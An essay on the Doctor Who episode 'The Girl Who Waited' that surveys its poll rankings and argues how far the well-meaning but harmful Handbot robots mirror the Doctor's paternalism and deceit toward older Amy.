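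Fans have generally rated the episode as good but not a classic. In a 2014 Doctor Who Magazine poll it came 91st out of 241 stories, according to the full list on the blog Musings of a Sci-Fi Fanatic, while "The Doctor's Wife" came 37th. Readers ranked "The Empty Child" and its second part seventh and "The Curse of the Black Spot" 227th, so they evidently didn't rate stories about misguided medical machines consistently high or low. In the magazine's 2023 poll, the episode missed the top five of the 39 Matt Smith stories, going by Tardis Musings' *DWM 60th Anniversary Poll (5)* (2023).

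It did better in Doctor Who TV's *Ultimate Doctor Who*, an earlier vote in which it reached the final twenty and finished 11th, with 4.5% of more than 18,000 votes. By 2024 it had dropped out of the top twenty in the same site's *The 20 Best Episodes of Doctor Who's Revival (Reader Ranking)*, which drew almost 14,000 votes. TARDIS Guide lists average ratings of about four out of five from its own users and from those of two other rating sites. One user notes in a review there that the series had featured robots with deadly cures several times before, and praises the episode for what it does with the waiting.

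The Handbots reappeared in *Doctor Who: Legacy*, a mobile puzzle game. A fan-written guide to the game, BreezeWiki's *Handbot*, says they have no capacity for sympathy or rational thought but are "not evil creatures", since they only follow their programming, even when people are desperate to leave. It lists six lettered models, as well as a Rorybot and a Giant Rorybot. Rory the Handbot, one of the player's companions, has a separate page.

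## The view that the Handbots resemble the Doctor

TVovermind's reviewer couldn't find a metaphor, but two other critics think the Handbots stand for the Doctor. Mooney, who calls them well-intentioned, adds that they are "the perfect metaphor" for Steven Moffat's version of the character, who keeps making mistakes because he doesn't realise that humans' needs differ from his. Mooney spends only a few sentences on the idea, while Michael G. McDunnah builds a whole review around it in The Unaffiliated Critic's *Doctor Who 6×10* (2011).

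McDunnah first argues that the Handbots are doctors, since they are medical droids, and that they mean well. But they aren't human and have no eyes, so they can't understand that they are about to destroy their patient. The Doctor isn't human either, and in this episode he has to see through the glasses Rory wears. The dialogue supports the comparison better than McDunnah indicates. In TARDIS Guide's transcript, the Doctor wonders why nobody gave the Handbot eyes, and soon afterwards tells Rory, "You will be my eyes and ears."

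McDunnah also sees the hospital as a second TARDIS. Its Interface offers to be Amy's guide, teacher and friend. A room with a central console leads to gardens, cinemas and aquariums, much as the Doctor once promised to take her anywhere and any time she wanted. She spends her life there running from danger, which makes her a warrior. In an earlier story Davros, who created the Daleks, accused the Doctor of turning ordinary people into weapons, and McDunnah thinks the older Amy is an example. He also finds meaning in the names on the two buttons, taking the waterfall to represent the excitement of life with the Doctor and the anchor to represent the stability a couple eventually needs.

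McDunnah's argument is a stretch where he links the two timestreams to the red and blue of the vortex that the TARDIS flies through, because the hospital's buttons are red and green. His main point, that the Doctor is unfailingly kind "but kindness can kill", doesn't depend on the colours.

Viewers had seen this sort of likeness before. *Words Win Wars* (Maan, 2014), a thesis on the Doctor's character, argues that *Doctor Who* uses "mirror figures" to remind viewers of his doubtful morals and his strangeness. In "The Beast Below" (2010) he resembles a tortured Star Whale, and in "Amy's Choice" (2010) a spiteful Dream Lord turns out to be his own dark side. In both stories a character states the likeness aloud. Amy, for example, describes the whale as very old, very kind and the last of its kind, and asks the Doctor if that sounds familiar. Nobody makes such a comparison with a Handbot, so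 the case for the likeness has to come from how the Doctor behaves. The closest anyone comes is when younger Amy points out that her older self didn't name her robot after him.

### A careless landing

The Doctor promises his friends sunsets and silver colonnades, then lands them in a quarantine. When Rory finds out how Amy has suffered as a result, he blames the Doctor and tells him he should look in a history book once in a while to check for outbreaks of plague. The Doctor replies, "That is not how I travel." This is the nearest he comes to the Handbots' "Statement rejected". He doesn't dispute what Rory has said, but he won't let it change what he does. Rory says that in that case he doesn't want to travel with him, and throws the glasses away.

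In his A.V. Club review, Bahn says the best thing about travelling with the Doctor is that he makes it all up as he goes along. Mooney admits that the adventures depend on the Doctor not knowing where he might land, but still thinks Rory has a very valid point.

A Handbot is more careful than the Doctor. It scans a patient before treating her, even if it draws the wrong conclusion. The Doctor could presumably have used his time machine to find out about the plague, but he prefers not to check.

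The Doctor's defence of the hospital is weaker evidence that he resembles the Handbots than it first seems. He repeats the hospital's own word when he calls it kind, but he also gives Rory a reason and asks him which he would choose. The Handbots never ask such a question. Moments later he warns Amy about the robots, so he clearly knows that a kind arrangement can be unsafe.

The Doctor is much worse at noticing what Amy needs from him. When older Amy tells him that she walked into the hospital and died, and asks if he has anything to say, he asks where she got a sonic screwdriver. Mooney's explanation is that thirty-six years are next to nothing to someone who lives for centuries, but practically a lifetime together for Amy and Rory. Gizmodo's review of the following episode describes older Amy as an exaggerated version of the ways he had already failed her, such as promising to be right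 back and then taking years. This part of the story fits Mooney's metaphor best, because the Doctor means well but doesn't seem to understand.

### Overruling older Amy

The Doctor's rescue plan needs older Amy's memory, so he asks to borrow her brain for a minute and says it won't hurt, "probably". When he then tells her that he is going to save her, she says no, but he continues, "Amy, you've got to help us help you." His words are similar to those of the first Handbot she met, which said, "Please let me help you."

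Older Amy objects that the rescue will kill her, much as younger Amy told the Handbot that its medicine would. The Doctor eventually answers, speaking to Rory behind a closed door, that older Amy is "not real". The Sci-Fi Christian's *TARDIS Talk* (2011) finds this hard to reconcile with a two-part story from earlier in the same series, in which the Doctor argued at length that the Gangers, artificial copies of factory workers, had as much right to exist as the originals. The review accuses him of using older Amy as a tool to undo his own mistake.

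The Doctor can be partly defended. A reader replying to Mooney's review argues that erasing older Amy isn't the same as killing her, since it spares her thirty-six years of suffering alone. Amy herself calls those years hell. Johanson even wonders if they fully happened, since Amy wasn't hungry after her first week and so has probably never eaten, but then asks whether that would make any difference to a woman who remembers them. But older Amy has considered the offer to undo her life and turned it down, so insisting that it would be good for her treats her much as the Handbots do.

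The Doctor, however, has two patients, and younger Amy, crying in the engine room, wants to be rescued. A Handbot could avoid doing harm by leaving Amy alone, but by this stage the Doctor can't, because he can respect one Amy's refusal only by ignoring the other's plea.

The Doctor could still have told older Amy the truth, but he lets her believe that he can take both Amys. *Who Review* (2011) says this Doctor lies unapologetically to get his companions to do what he thinks they should. The blogger couldn't recall him deceiving them like this since "The Daleks" in 1963, when he wanted an excuse to explore a planet. The Handbots, by contrast, never trick anyone. They are wrong about Amy, but they announce what they are doing and give no sign that they think it unkind.

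The Doctor is probably right that the TARDIS can't carry two Amys, because it starts throwing sparks as soon as they exist together. But when Rory asks whether he always knew that saving both would never work, the Doctor avoids the question and says only that he promised to save Amy, and there she is.

While older Amy stands outside the door that the Doctor has just slammed, five more Handbots arrive and repeat their two sentences. This is the only time the transcript marks their words as audible inside the TARDIS. The robots say "This is a kindness" so often that one more repetition proves little, but here Rory and the Doctor have to listen to it, and it describes the Doctor's act at least as well as the robots'. The Sci-Fi Christian had already applied the phrase to another of his decisions, wiping the memories of an earlier companion, Donna Noble. The review accepts that this was a kindness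 within the story, but asks how often people in real life commit injustices and call them kindnesses.

### Rory at the door

When the Doctor leaves the choice at the door to Rory, Rory replies, "You're turning me into you." In What to Watch's summary of the episode, this scene gives Rory a rare insight into the dilemmas the Doctor faces every day. Mooney, however, thinks the Doctor has already decided, because younger Amy is aboard and the door is closed. In Mooney's view, he is only trying to make Rory validate his decision. Mooney adds that the Doctor does this all the time on a larger scale, altering billions of lives wherever he lands.

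This accusation fits the robots less well than the one about the history book, because a Handbot never asks a relative to share the blame. The accusation is about how someone behaves when he knows what is at stake and has decided that he is entitled to make the decision.

Rory had already begun to behave similarly, though. When older Amy first explained that time would be rewritten, he asked if that wasn't a good thing. After she refused to help, he held up the Time Glass so that she would have to refuse her weeping younger self directly. This was kinder than the Doctor's lie, and it let the two women talk, but he was also trying to overcome her refusal.

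McDunnah writes that Rory says he can't do it "but he does do it", which doesn't quite match the transcript. At the last moment Rory apologises and unlatches the door, and he would have let the older Amy in if she hadn't asked him not to. Looking back at the episode for Doctor Who TV four years later, Anna Rinaldi contrasts Rory's uncertainty with the "manipulative and dishonest" Doctor, because Rory accepts that both Amys are living people.

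### What older Amy agrees to

Older Amy agrees to help with the rescue, but this doesn't excuse the Doctor, because he got her agreement with a promise he couldn't keep. Her second agreement, when she tells Rory not to let her in, is harder to dismiss, because by then she seems to understand that only one Amy can leave.

Doux Reviews (2011) stresses that it was Amy who chose to let go, for all the Doctor's lies and Rory's indecision. Johanson was relieved, because she had feared that something would kill older Amy and conveniently remove the dilemma. FictionMachine, however, calls older Amy's change of heart "safe" and "an emotional cop-out". Mooney also thinks it is a bit of a cop-out, because it partly validates what the Doctor has done. Mooney would have preferred older Amy to assert her right to exist until the end.

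She very nearly does, since in the same speech she promises to fight to the end. Her change of mind is also less spontaneous than FictionMachine suggests. She has just watched Rory carry her younger self away, and tells him he used to look at her like that. The earlier conversation through the Time Glass had already reminded her how much she loved him.

Rory can leave the older Amy, as The Sci-Fi Christian puts it, only because she gives him permission. Her consent does less to excuse the Doctor. He slammed the door while she was running towards it, with no reason to think she would forgive him, and she gave her permission with the robots closing in. Like a patient who accepts a treatment after the nurse has locked the ward, she hadn't been asked. Still, she does accept, which makes the ending a sacrifice and not simply an abandonment. She also stops fighting the Handbots, after thirty-six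 years of avoiding their touch.

### What the Doctor knows

Mooney's metaphor depends on the Doctor not knowing any better. That is true when he lands, and more or less true when he asks tactless questions afterwards, but at the door he knows what he is doing. He told younger Amy what the medicine would do to her, so he must know what awaits the older one, and he says "I'm sorry" before he shuts her out. Johanson thinks one shot of his face shows him recognising, for once, that everything really is his fault, and Setchfield describes Smith as looking "broken and guilt-haunted". McDunnah's own review also supports this reading. McDunnah quotes the Doctor, two episodes earlier, hoping that there is still someone in the universe he hasn't harmed, and traces his growing awareness of what he does to the people he loves.

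The Handbots have no such awareness. Nisbett and Paul (2021), in *From Cybermen to the TARDIS*, a study of the series' robots, group the episode with others about malfunctioning technology that can't tell right from wrong or override its programming. They draw no parallel with the Doctor. If they are right about the robots, it makes sense to blame the Doctor for lying to Amy but not to blame a Handbot for ignoring her.

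The blog post *Why “The Girl Who Waited” is the Best NuWho Episode* calls the robots "unintentionally murderous" and the Doctor a monster who grieves for a lost companion as people grieve for a pet, and then gets another. This reading leaves out the Doctor's good intentions, which made the comparison with the Handbots interesting. He locks one Amy out because he has promised to save the other, and it plainly hurts him.

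The Doctor therefore only partly resembles the Handbots. Both try to help even when their help is refused, but the Doctor understands the harm this does. That understanding makes his conduct at the door worse than theirs, and it also gives him a chance to behave differently.

It is less clear that anyone can argue with the Doctor. His only concession to older Amy in this episode, that both Amys can come, is a lie. The latch is better evidence, since he leaves Rory able to overrule him and doesn't try to stop Rory from unlatching the door. Johanson predicted that the Doctor wouldn't change, and nothing in this episode suggests that he will start checking for plague. But in the next episode, "The God Complex", he tells Amy that he took her with him because he was vain and wanted to be adored (quoted in the m0vie blog's review, 2011). At the end of that episode he takes her and Rory home, which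 is roughly what Rory had asked for.
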